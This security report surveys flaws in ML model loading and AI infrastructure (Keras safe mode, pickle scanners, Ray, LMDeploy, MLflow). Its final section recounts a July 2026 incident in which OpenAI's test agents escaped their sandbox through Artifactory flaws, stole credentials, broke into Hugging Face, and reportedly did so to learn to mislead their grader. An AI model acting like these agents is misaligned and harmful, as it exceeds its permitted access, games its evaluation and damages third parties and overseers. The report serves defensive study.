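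Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, at first declined to fix the third Keras flaw. It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that "safe_mode" was perhaps a poor name. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw. Google's view is the more cautious one for users to follow, but users first see the feature's name, which contradicts that view.

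Keras's safe mode failed again soon afterwards, through the flaw that scored 9.8 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2025-49655 Detail* (October 2025) traces it to a component for using PyTorch modules inside a Keras model. Version 3.11.3 fixed this flaw too.

NVD lists only versions from 3.11.0 up to that fix as affected, so that release apparently introduced the flaw. A team still on 3.9 would have avoided it but lacked some of the earlier fixes. Many users are even further behind. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer version 3 releases. Downloads are a rough measure of users because automated systems fetch the same old version repeatedly, but those systems load models too.

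### Practitioners' trust in "safe" features

The names of these features affect how people judge them. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people from the machine learning field without telling them that the survey was about security. The 53 who had loaded or shared models saw two short programs that loaded a Keras model and differed only in whether safe mode was on. With safe mode off, they rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 44 worried that the model might run code. With it on, the average was 7.8 and only eight still worried, four of them security specialists.

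A similar pair of programs for PyTorch showed a smaller effect. Turning on the restricted loader raised average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number of participants who worried about code fell from 28 to 13. So participants trusted Keras's safe mode more than PyTorch's restricted loader, although the PyTorch mode accepts far less. The name may be one reason. Another is that the survey told participants they would have to get the model's definition separately, perhaps by importing shared code, which would make a sensible person uneasy.

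The survey is limited because the researchers recruited only 53 people, through social media and personal contact. Showing the same program twice with one word changed also draws attention to that word, which may have increased the effect. It is reasonable to be more comfortable with safe mode on, because it blocks some attacks. But the survey shows fairly well that the setting removed nearly all worry about an attack that was still possible.

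Thirty-nine of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs in the study with documented scanning.

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about trust_remote_code and its PyTorch counterpart, and found many users who thought the setting only let the library read descriptive information about a model. They don't say how many, and people who post about a setting are more likely than others to be confused by it. Other developers understood the risk and refused to turn the setting on. Some of them copied the model's code and edited it by hand, which required them to read it.

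### Scanners, restricted loaders and data-only formats

The safeguards differ in what they allow by default. A scanner accepts a file unless it detects something harmful. A restricted loader blocks any function that is not on a list of permitted functions. A data-only format does not let a file specify functions to call.

Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners and two restricted loaders on the same 336 pickle models. The set had 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research.

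| Safeguard | How it decides | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for dangerous actions | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits a fixed list of functions | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | Permits a list worked out for each library | 84 | 201 |

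The scanners let most harmless models through and missed some malicious ones. The restricted loaders made the opposite mistake.

Scanners have a further problem with numbers, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose that one model in 10,000 is malicious and that ModelScan performs as it did in this test, catching 89.3% of malicious models and wrongly flagging 6.3% of the others. Then the share of its alerts that are real is:

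(0.893 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.893 × 0.0001 + 0.063 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

That is about one alert in 700. The rate of false alarms is probably lower across a whole hub, since the test included several libraries whose models use unusual functions. But even a tenth of the rate in the test would make the real alerts hard to find, and people who see hundreds of false warnings stop reading them.

Digregorio and colleagues also tested Hugging Face's scanners on demonstration files for the six flaws they had found, with the company's permission and several weeks after the flaws had become public. The hub runs several scanners on each file and shows the most severe result. It labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never labelled the sixth. None of the scanners could check the type of file labelled "Safe", so "not checked" would have been more accurate. The hub also labelled two harmless Keras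 models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of component that can carry code.

Restricted loading is stronger than scanning because a scanner's maintainer has to anticipate every harmful thing a program might do, while an attacker has to find only one that the maintainer missed. No program can correctly judge whether every other program will do harm. The maintainer of a restricted loader only has to list what a legitimate model needs. If that list is too short, a harmless model fails to load and somebody complains, whereas a gap in a scanner's list may go unnoticed.

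A safeguard that blocks too many models can lead developers to turn it off. PyTorch's restricted loader is the default from version 2.6, but in a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found 219 (15.4%) with at least one model that it blocks. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turn the restricted loader off in their own code so that their models will load. Flair users then lose its protection and may not know it.

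To address this, the researchers built PickleBall, which analyses the source code of a library such as flair to work out which types of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. It then makes a policy for that library, which a replacement for Python's pickle loader enforces. Making a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added less than 2% to the typical loading time.

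PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, against 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. All of the improvement came from four of the 16 libraries in the test, because PyTorch's loader rejected every model from those four. On the other 12, PyTorch's loader accepted every model and PickleBall rejected two. Of the 51 models PickleBall rejected in total, 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Without those two versions, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%. A developer who works mainly with language models would probably see a rate closer to that.

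PickleBall missed none of the 84 malicious models it was tested on, but its true miss rate on similar models could still be as high as 3.5%. The 84 models were also not designed to defeat PickleBall, as a determined attacker's would be. Its policies can also permit far more than models use. For one speech-recognition library, the models used three imported functions or classes, and the policy permitted 767. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, though they know of no such attack. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

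Hugging Face released the safetensors format for model weights in 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how they are arranged, with no function calls for a loader to execute. Independent auditors have examined the format's security. A program that reads these files can still have bugs, but its developers have only a small, fixed set of operations to implement correctly, and they don't have to judge whether a file's creator meant harm.

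The drawback is that the file does not include the model's structure, which usually has to come from the loading library and sometimes from the publisher's own Python code. Using the publisher's code brings back the danger. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, is a compromise that describes the structure using a limited set of standard operations. The scikit-learn documentation calls it the "most secure solution" for saving models. But ONNX suits running a finished model much better than training it further, and converting a model to it does not always work.

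### Failures outside the weight file

A repository with safetensors weights still contains other files, such as settings and a chat template, and the template flaws in serving software have shown that one of those files can be enough for an attack. A more serious flaw in Transformers let a malicious settings file run code on the machine that loaded the model, without warning and even when the user had refused custom code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (4 June 2026). The code came in through a feature that fetches kernels, small programs that speed up calculations on graphics processors.

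Pluto Security reported the flaw to Hugging Face in February 2026, and version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March. The library no longer lets values from a downloaded settings file reach the code that fetches kernels, and it asks for explicit consent before loading kernels from untrusted sources. The public record, CVE-2026-4372, did not appear until 24 May, so for eleven weeks after the fix, users had no CVE from which to learn why they needed to update.

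Accounts of this flaw differ on which systems were at risk. GCVE (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, while SiliconANGLE reports that the flaw began with version 4.56.0 in August 2025 and affected only systems with an optional package installed. Pluto estimates that the vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times in six months, but the number of exposed machines must be far smaller, because the flaw involves an optional package and automated systems do much of the downloading. GCVE rates the severity at 7.8, and CISA knew of no attacks when it assessed the flaw on 26 May.

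More flaws in the same safeguard followed within months:

| Published | Library | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | Transformers | For one type of model, a downloaded file could override the user's refusal of custom code | Not stated |
| 28 July 2026 | diffusers, for image-generating models | Three flaws let a malicious repository run code on the machine that loaded it | Not stated |
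| 1 September 2026 | Transformers | The library saved outside code to disk before asking for consent | None at publication |

The first of these is CVE-2026-5241, also listed at GCVE (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports the diffusers flaws in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes the September flaw, which is milder because the saved code does not run without consent. But the code stays on the disk after a refusal, and a later load that the user trusts might use it. CERT/CC advises users to inspect or clear the folder where the library keeps such files.

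Six flaws were found in a little over three months partly because people were looking for them, as with SGLang. But a consent setting is also hard to maintain in a large library, because every feature that might fetch code has to check it, and developers can forget to add the check to new features. MLflow's permission checks failed in the same way. A data-only format doesn't depend on developers remembering to add these checks.

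### Loading outside models and datasets

Frontier developers may load other people's models to compare them with their own, test a tool on them, or distil them, which means training a new model on their outputs. SiliconANGLE lists automated systems for evaluating models among the most exposed to the Transformers flaw. Such a system may load a new model every few hours with nobody watching, and it often has credentials for fetching the next one.

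The major open releases Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all use safetensors. But Kellas and colleagues found that some people who adapted these models and shared the results had added a pickle file with their training settings, which developers rarely need. Companies that fetch models through an internal copy of the hub could set it to accept only safetensors weights and the few other files a model requires. This would keep out most pickles before any engineer had to decide whether to load one.

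A person needs to review custom code before it runs. For an important model, a developer can avoid running the publisher's code by waiting until the loading library supports the model's architecture, or by writing its own implementation, which is a modest job for a company that already designs architectures. If the developer has to run the publisher's code, it should pin the version that somebody reviewed. Otherwise the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can change the code after the review.

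None of the settings in this section is reliable enough to be the only protection, so the machine that opens an outside model should have no access to anything worth stealing, such as the company's own weights or credentials for other systems. It should also be disconnected from the internet once the files have arrived. Disconnecting it would have stopped the June flaw in Transformers, which depended on fetching more code during loading. Starting from a clean machine each time also removes leftovers like those in the September flaw.

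Such isolation is less of a burden than it may seem, because very little has to leave the machine. Distillation requires only the outside model's outputs, and a comparison requires only the answers or scores. If the company needs the weights, it can convert them to safetensors on the isolated machine and copy out only that file. Hostile code could still tamper with the weights during the conversion, but it could not use the file to run anything on the next machine. The outputs and weights still come from an untrusted source, and a model trained on them might pick up bad behavior that file scanners don't look for.

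Datasets need the same treatment as model files. Some come with scripts that run when a user loads the dataset, and the researchers who monitored Hugging Face found poisoned ones. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face also involved a malicious dataset. If a dataset is available as plain text or tables, a developer can download those files without the script.

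## Attacks on systems in use

A company can take the machine it uses to open other people's models offline, but a model server has to accept requests, and some training clusters are exposed to the internet by misconfiguration. Evidence about attacks on these systems comes from scans, decoys and investigations of break-ins, which are easy to confuse. A scan counts the servers reachable from the internet, whether or not anyone has attacked them. A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake server that a monitoring team puts online to record what attackers try. Only an investigation of a real victim's machines can confirm that an attack worked.

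### The dispute over Ray

Ray, the best documented case, is open-source software that runs Python programs across many machines. Companies use it to train and serve models. TechTarget reports, citing Oligo, that Ray's developer, Anyscale, listed Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's production users. Users submit programs, called jobs, to a Ray cluster. Until late 2025 Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach the job interface could run code on the cluster.

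The security firm Bishop Fox found this flaw in August 2023, and attackers were using it by September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. Bishop Fox warned that an intruder could take any data or files stored in a cluster. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* reports that on a cloud service the intruder could also get powerful account credentials.

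Anyscale responded in November 2023 that it had fixed four of the five reported flaws, but that it did not consider the missing login a vulnerability, "or even a bug". Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so its security boundary has to be outside the cluster. Anyscale also worried that users would rely too much on a login and neglect securing the surrounding network, but it promised to add one as an extra layer of security.

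This position is consistent, and PyTorch takes the same one on its distributed features, but it depends on operators keeping Ray on a guarded network, and many did not. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), Oligo's report on the later attacks, adds that a disputed flaw has no corrected version to install, so operators who rely on updates never deal with it. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the flaw "Disputed".

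Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added the login almost two years after the promise but left it off by default. That day VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVEs, issued one for the default setting. Six days later, VulnCheck withdrew it at MITRE's request. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), this was because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and the new CVE conflicted with the disputed one.

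Anyscale has since decided to turn the login on by default. According to Ray's documentation, this applies to local clusters from version 2.59, with some exceptions, and to all clusters from version 2.61. Every machine and user in a cluster shares a single login secret that does not expire, so the login has the same weakness as NVIDIA's shared key.

### Campaigns against exposed clusters

In March 2024, Oligo described a campaign against Ray that it named ShadowRay, and in November 2025 it described a second campaign by different attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet at the time of the second campaign, up from a few thousand. The figures come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and include some decoys. A chart caption in the same report gives the growth as tenfold, which doesn't fit a rise from a few thousand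 to 230,000, so the trend is less certain than the 230,000 figure suggests.

The number of compromised servers is much less clear. Looking back at the first campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz write in one place that thousands of servers were exposed and in another that thousands had been compromised. Both could be true if attackers had compromised most of the exposed servers, but it seems more likely that the second statement is imprecise. For the second campaign, they say only that "a portion" of the exposed servers were vulnerable or already compromised.

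The researchers examined individual victims, and their findings are the strongest evidence in the public record. The attackers submitted jobs through the open interface and used Ray's own scheduling to run their programs on every machine in a cluster. One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Most of the programs mined cryptocurrency. The attackers aimed to use about 60% of a cluster's computing power so that the owner would be slower to notice. Rival gangs deleted each other's mining software. The attackers also used the clusters to attack websites and to look for more exposed Ray servers.

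At least one credential theft is documented, in which attackers took a password that gave full control of a database behind a working application. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw cloud credentials on many of the compromised machines but don't show that anyone used them.

### A flaw that reached developers' laptops

Even a developer who kept Ray off the internet and ran it only on a laptop was at risk from CVE-2025-62593, which Anyscale disclosed and fixed in version 2.52.0. Anyscale's account of the flaw, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), explains that Ray tried to refuse requests from web pages by checking how each request identified itself, but a page could change that identification in Firefox and Safari. Researchers combined this with a known way of making a browser treat an outside site as part of the user's own machine, which let a malicious page or advertisement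 run commands on the laptop. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports a severity score of 9.4 under version 4 of CVSS.

This flaw weakens Anyscale's original argument, because the attack crossed the network boundary through the developer's own browser. Saglam now recommends the login as a "direct and effective control", since a hostile page cannot read or guess the secret.

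OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) reports a gap in the repair too. Up to version 2.53.0, Ray's protection against requests from web pages covered requests to create or change something but not requests to delete it, so a page could still delete jobs or shut down a model service.

*RondoDox Botnet* (Godinho) reports that decoys run by the security company Bitsight recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE and the fixed version came out. Researchers' demonstration code was already public. The attempt came from RondoDox, a botnet, or network of hijacked machines under one group's control. Its operators had built the attack wrongly, because their requests were labelled as coming from a browser. Ray's weak check did catch such requests, so the attempt would have failed on a real server.

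CISA put the flaw on its KEV list on 17 August 2026, nearly nine months after the fix and far too late to serve as a first warning to patch. It gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, a short deadline it reserves for flaws it considers especially risky. Saglam accepts the listing as accurate but describes no victim, so CISA's judgement is the main public evidence that attacks with this flaw have worked.

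### From disclosure to attack

Several monitoring teams measured how quickly attackers began exploiting newly published flaws in 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) covers LMDeploy's SSRF flaw, and Sysdig also tracked attacks on a code-execution flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. The security company watchTowr, quoted by SecurityWeek, tracked attacks on MLflow's second SSRF flaw. CrowdSec, which pools attack reports from its users, watched for attempts to bypass MLflow's login.

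| Software and flaw | Start of the clock | First recorded attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | CVE published, 26 November 2025 | Two days earlier | Godinho |
| Langflow, code execution | Advisory, 17 March 2026 | Within 20 hours | Sysdig |
| LMDeploy, SSRF | Main GitHub advisory, 21 April 2026 | After 12 hours 31 minutes | Sysdig |
| MLflow, login bypass | Monitoring began, 24 June 2026 | After 26 days | CrowdSec |
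| MLflow, SSRF | CVE assigned, 17 August 2026 | Within hours | watchTowr, in SecurityWeek |

These times depend heavily on which disclosure date they are measured from. LMDeploy's developers had published the flaw on their project page on 18 April, three and a half days before the first attempt. Sysdig left that date out because such pages are hard to search, which is a fair choice, but an attacker who follows the project would have seen the notice. The national database created its record about 30 hours before the attempt. The difference is larger for MLflow. Cyber Daily dates the first disclosure to 2 August, which makes the interval about 15 days instead of "within hours".

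Sysdig also set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the main advisory appeared, so it would have missed any earlier attacks. Companies that sell protection have more reason to publicize an attack that came after twelve hours than one that came after three months. The table therefore shows how fast attackers can be but gives little evidence of their usual speed.

No public attack code existed for either of Sysdig's cases at the time. Sysdig thinks the LMDeploy attacker worked from the advisory, which named the affected file and the missing check. It argues that language models now make it easy to turn an advisory into an attack. That is plausible, but Sysdig doesn't show that this attacker used a language model.

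When a flaw becomes public before a fix is ready, projects usually take longer to repair it than attackers took to make their first attempt on LMDeploy. SGLang took nine days to repair its chat-template flaw, about 17 times as long, and its six flaws of 30 July had no patches when they were published. The comparison is rough because it sets one project's repairs against attacks on another, but an operator of SGLang could not have counted on attackers being slower.

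LMDeploy and MLflow both had fixed versions by the time the warnings about attacks came out, so the delay was in operators installing them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirms that CISA added the MLflow flaw to the KEV list on 19 August. CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix it. Even the three days allowed for Ray would have been too long for LMDeploy, which was not on the list when Sysdig published.

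If attackers can strike within a day, operators need protections that work before a patch is in place. For SSRF, Sysdig most emphasizes a setting in Amazon's cloud that requires a token to access the service holding a machine's credentials. An attacker exploiting a flaw like LMDeploy's cannot obtain that token. Sysdig also advises operators to let model servers connect only to model storage and logging systems.

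### What the attackers wanted

The LMDeploy attacker first requested cloud credentials. Over eight minutes and ten requests, the attacker then looked for databases and other services behind the server, and tried a function that disconnects machines in a serving cluster. Sysdig points out that model servers often have broad permissions, including access to stored models and training data, so one successful request could expose much more than the server. Attackers who targeted MLflow's SSRF flaw also sought cloud credentials, and those who attacked Langflow took keys.

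Computing power is the other clear motive. Attackers can make money from it immediately, without knowing what the victim does. RondoDox, which mainly floods websites with traffic, also installs cryptocurrency-mining software.

Counts of attempts are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Godinho's decoys recorded up to 15,000 RondoDox attempts in a day, but he traced nearly nine months of attacks to only 16 addresses. The group tried 174 flaws, almost half of them for only one day. Between October 2025 and January 2026, GreyNoise, which monitors scanning across the internet, recorded 91,403 sessions on decoys of Ollama, a program for running open models. It identified two campaigns among those sessions.

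Some attackers are more selective. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes thefts of credentials from a program's memory and tools adapted to the internal workings of each AI service. CrowdSec also judged the attacks on MLflow's login to be selective, and most seemed to come from rented cloud servers. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* notes that few decoys yet imitate AI systems, so some of this activity may have gone unrecorded.

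None of these reports shows an attacker stealing model weights. The closest case is again ShadowRay. Lumelsky and Elbaz found custom models on some of the compromised machines, and one server was connected to storage holding a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They write that the attackers "could steal" such models, but present no evidence that anyone did. The attackers had time to copy that much data, since it takes about 32 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and their remote connection to one compromised cluster stayed open for 22 hours.

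The miners may not have cared about the models, because mining pays at once, whereas an unknown company's image classifier may have no buyer. That explanation fits criminals who attack whatever they find, and decoys mostly attract such criminals. An intruder who wants one frontier developer's weights has no reason to probe random addresses, and may prefer to use a stolen password or an unpublished flaw.

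Decoys that wait for network requests also can't record attacks that arrive inside a model file or start from another machine in a private cluster. This may be why SSRF and missing authentication stand out in the monitoring reports, while unsafe deserialization hardly appears, even though it is very common in the vulnerability records.

Theft of weights would also be harder to notice than cryptocurrency mining, because copying a file leaves the original in place and does not put a heavy load on processors. A company that discovered such a theft would have strong commercial reasons not to disclose it. The lack of a public case is fairly good evidence that ordinary criminals are not yet stealing weights on a large scale, but very weak evidence about whether a careful, well-funded intruder has stolen any.

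## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and evaluation harnesses

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the attackers in those monitoring reports, the models started from the inside. Hugging Face published two accounts in July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Together they describe in unusual detail how old kinds of bug can break the isolation around a frontier developer's evaluations.

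### The test and its sandbox

The models were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working attack. Academic researchers built its 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities in popular software such as the Linux kernel (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). In the first published results, the best model solved only 157 of the tasks.

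OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Most of the activity came from agents (AI systems that act through software tools) running an internal research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells a version of, played a smaller part.

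Each run of the test had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. These controls were supposed to stop unauthorized outbound traffic, block access to forbidden sites and show which model had done what on the network.

Many tasks need extra software packages, however, so OpenAI let the runs fetch them from its own installation of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on, so the containers didn't have to contact public sites themselves. This arrangement is common and sensible, but it meant that every run could reach a server with internet access, and many runs logged in to that server with the same credential.

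### From the first alert to recognition

The first signs appeared during ordinary training, weeks before the hacking test went wrong. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach, so it tried to get them through an SSRF flaw in Artifactory but failed. Other agents succeeded on 26 May, and around the same time an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had accessed the internet without permission. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a faulty token check to become administrators of Artifactory.

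A monitoring tool raised the first security alert on 27 June, when it detected scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. This was an understandable mistake, because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking even when the test is working as intended.

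Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders took it offline after finding that somebody had administrator control of it. They brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, without the shared credential and with the known routes blocked, and reported the token flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came online. Hundreds of agents used Artifactory to share what they found. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to mislead the test's automated grader.

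On 9 July one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. The next day another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to take over parts of its production systems. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a timeline, and noze's summary of it, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, reports about 17,600 actions, 44% of them on Saturday 11 July. The intrusion ended on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network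 access.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alert, this time about unusual activity by Artifactory accounts in OpenAI's research environment, led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these during its response, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

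OpenAI recognized what had happened 23 days after the first alert and a week after the intrusion had ended. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the July break-in, since the agents later found another way out, but it could have started the investigation eight days sooner. Hugging Face also failed to connect the warnings it had. According to noze, several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they needed. Both companies had some of the right monitoring but were slow to act on it.

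### The flaws on both sides

The table covers the main software flaws. The controls in its last column would have limited the damage, but few would have been enough alone.

| Component | Bug class | General effect | Limiting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Artifactory | SSRF | Sandboxed runs reached the internet through the server | A separate firewall that lets the server reach only approved sites |
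| OpenAI's Artifactory | Faulty token check | An ordinary login became an administrator's | Runs that can only download packages, with no access to account functions |
| OpenAI's Artifactory | Path traversal in the image cache | An outside container image took the place of a trusted one | A signature check on the machine that loads the image |
| OpenAI's Artifactory | Unsafe deserialization | Agents ran code on the server and took its signing key | A data-only format, and a signing key kept elsewhere |
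| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Unchecked reference to a local file | Workers disclosed their own files, including credentials | No valuable credentials on machines that open strangers' data |
| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Template injection | Agents ran code on the workers | A sandboxed template engine |
| An OpenAI server | Known Linux kernel flaw, unpatched | Agents escaped from a container to the machine beneath it | Prompt patching and a separate virtual machine for each run |

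All seven are conventional bugs. The template injection is in the same class as the chat-template flaws in SGLang and llama-cpp-python. The kernel flaw already had a CVE and a public demonstration of how to exploit it. The image cache flaw is labeled path traversal based on JFrog's description that a user could write data outside the intended folder. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run loaded the substituted image.

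The agents did not need all of these flaws to reach Hugging Face. They got out of OpenAI in July mainly through SSRF. OpenAI reports that the substituted image and the kernel flaw, which agents used on 19 July, did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise. The agents already had administrator access at Hugging Face when they used the unsafe deserialization on 13 July.

Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described both flaws in its dataset processing as ways to run code. The later timeline corrected this, and noze stresses that the file-reading flaw exposed a worker's secrets without running any code. A template sandbox or a ban on custom dataset scripts would therefore have left that flaw open. The workers' list of permitted web addresses did not cover files on the worker itself.

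Excessive permissions then caused much of the damage. According to noze, a shared connector at Hugging Face had administrator rights over several clusters because of a setup error, and one stolen credential was enough to use those rights. A compromised worker could also read a key for signing identity tokens, and another key gave access to the company's private network. noze concludes that these ordinary configuration mistakes mattered more than the previously unknown flaws. That seems right for Hugging Face, where a bad file on one worker should have exposed little more than that worker.

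### What the agents reached

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and took full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They obtained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, created a highly privileged program in another and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. Following Hugging Face's account, noze instead reports administrator-equivalent access to several clusters.

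The same report describes a serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 entries in the service where the company stores passwords and keys. They used stolen cloud credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet. The first break-in made this compromise easier, because earlier agents had left key material in parts of the Artifactory store that anyone on the network could read.

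Agents also used one person's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 to store files, and they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application did not require a login. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform and isolation were not breached.

OpenAI states that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. It doesn't say whether the agents could have reached any model weights. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small applications that users host on its site), and verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

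Some private data left Hugging Face. noze lists five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and to CyberGym, a related test, and says agents read an internal database but did not change it. OpenAI traces one private 731-megabyte file to a user's account, so noze goes too far in concluding that customer data was unaffected.

The accounts also differ slightly on source code. OpenAI writes that agents changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal, which was closed without reaching production. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes. The review may have covered only what remained after the cleanup.

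### Artifactory's flaws and fixes

JFrog announced fixes on 27 July. Willison (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15, and ToolsLib (2026) reports that BleepingComputer also counted eight. JFrog's security advisories list 13 CVEs with that date, nine of them fixed in 7.161.15. The other four affect only older releases.

Judging by JFrog's short descriptions, three of the nine flaws are SSRF, one is path traversal and one is unsafe deserialization. The other four are faulty identity or permission checks. JFrog had already disclosed another unsafe deserialization flaw in Artifactory in May 2022.

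JFrog rated all three SSRF flaws as medium, but the same class of flaw defeated the main restriction in OpenAI's sandbox. A company that patches high and critical flaws first would have delayed fixing it.

According to ToolsLib, the release notes warn that an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if an operator allows anonymous access, which is off by default. OpenAI's report says anyone could read parts of its Artifactory store without logging in, so OpenAI may have turned the setting on. But JFrog later disclosed a flaw that could give a stranger an anonymous user's access even with the setting off.

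JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the most important factor in security. It reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". That event can't be the one in early July, because agents were still exploiting unknown Artifactory flaws on 13 July. The token flaw that OpenAI reported on 6 July seems to be CVE-2026-65616, and JFrog published the CVE record 21 days later. Three weeks is a respectable time for a coordinated repair, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because its agents found a new route within two days.

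JFrog's list contains 43 Artifactory CVEs published between 27 July and 28 August, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. Most of the rise probably reflects closer scrutiny by people, and perhaps by models.

Attackers have since used some of these flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) reports that CISA added a critical login bypass to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list on 2 September, five days after JFrog disclosed the flaw. On 11 September CISA added two more, including one from the 27 July group. Companies that run Artifactory for reasons unrelated to AI therefore had the same work to do as OpenAI.

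### Barriers that share a service

OpenAI had more than one barrier around its tests, but they depended on the same server. A simple calculation with assumed numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a sandbox has two barriers and that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If two barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both fail at once one time in a hundred. But if they always fail together because they depend on one service, the rate stays at one in ten, and the second barrier adds no protection.

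Partial dependence is also costly. Suppose the shared service fails 2% of the time and defeats both barriers when it does. To keep each barrier's total failure rate at one in ten, each must also fail separately in about 8.2% of the remaining cases. The chance that both fail is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082² ≈ 0.027

If a shared cause accounts for only a fifth of each barrier's failures, a joint failure is more than two and a half times as likely as it would be if the barriers failed independently.

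More runs also make an escape more likely. If each run has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of 100 runs escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI's runs were not independent, because agents passed on what they learned, so one success could help all the others. Nobody knows the real failure rates of such barriers, and a determined attacker doesn't fail at random. The calculation only shows how much depends on the barriers being separate.

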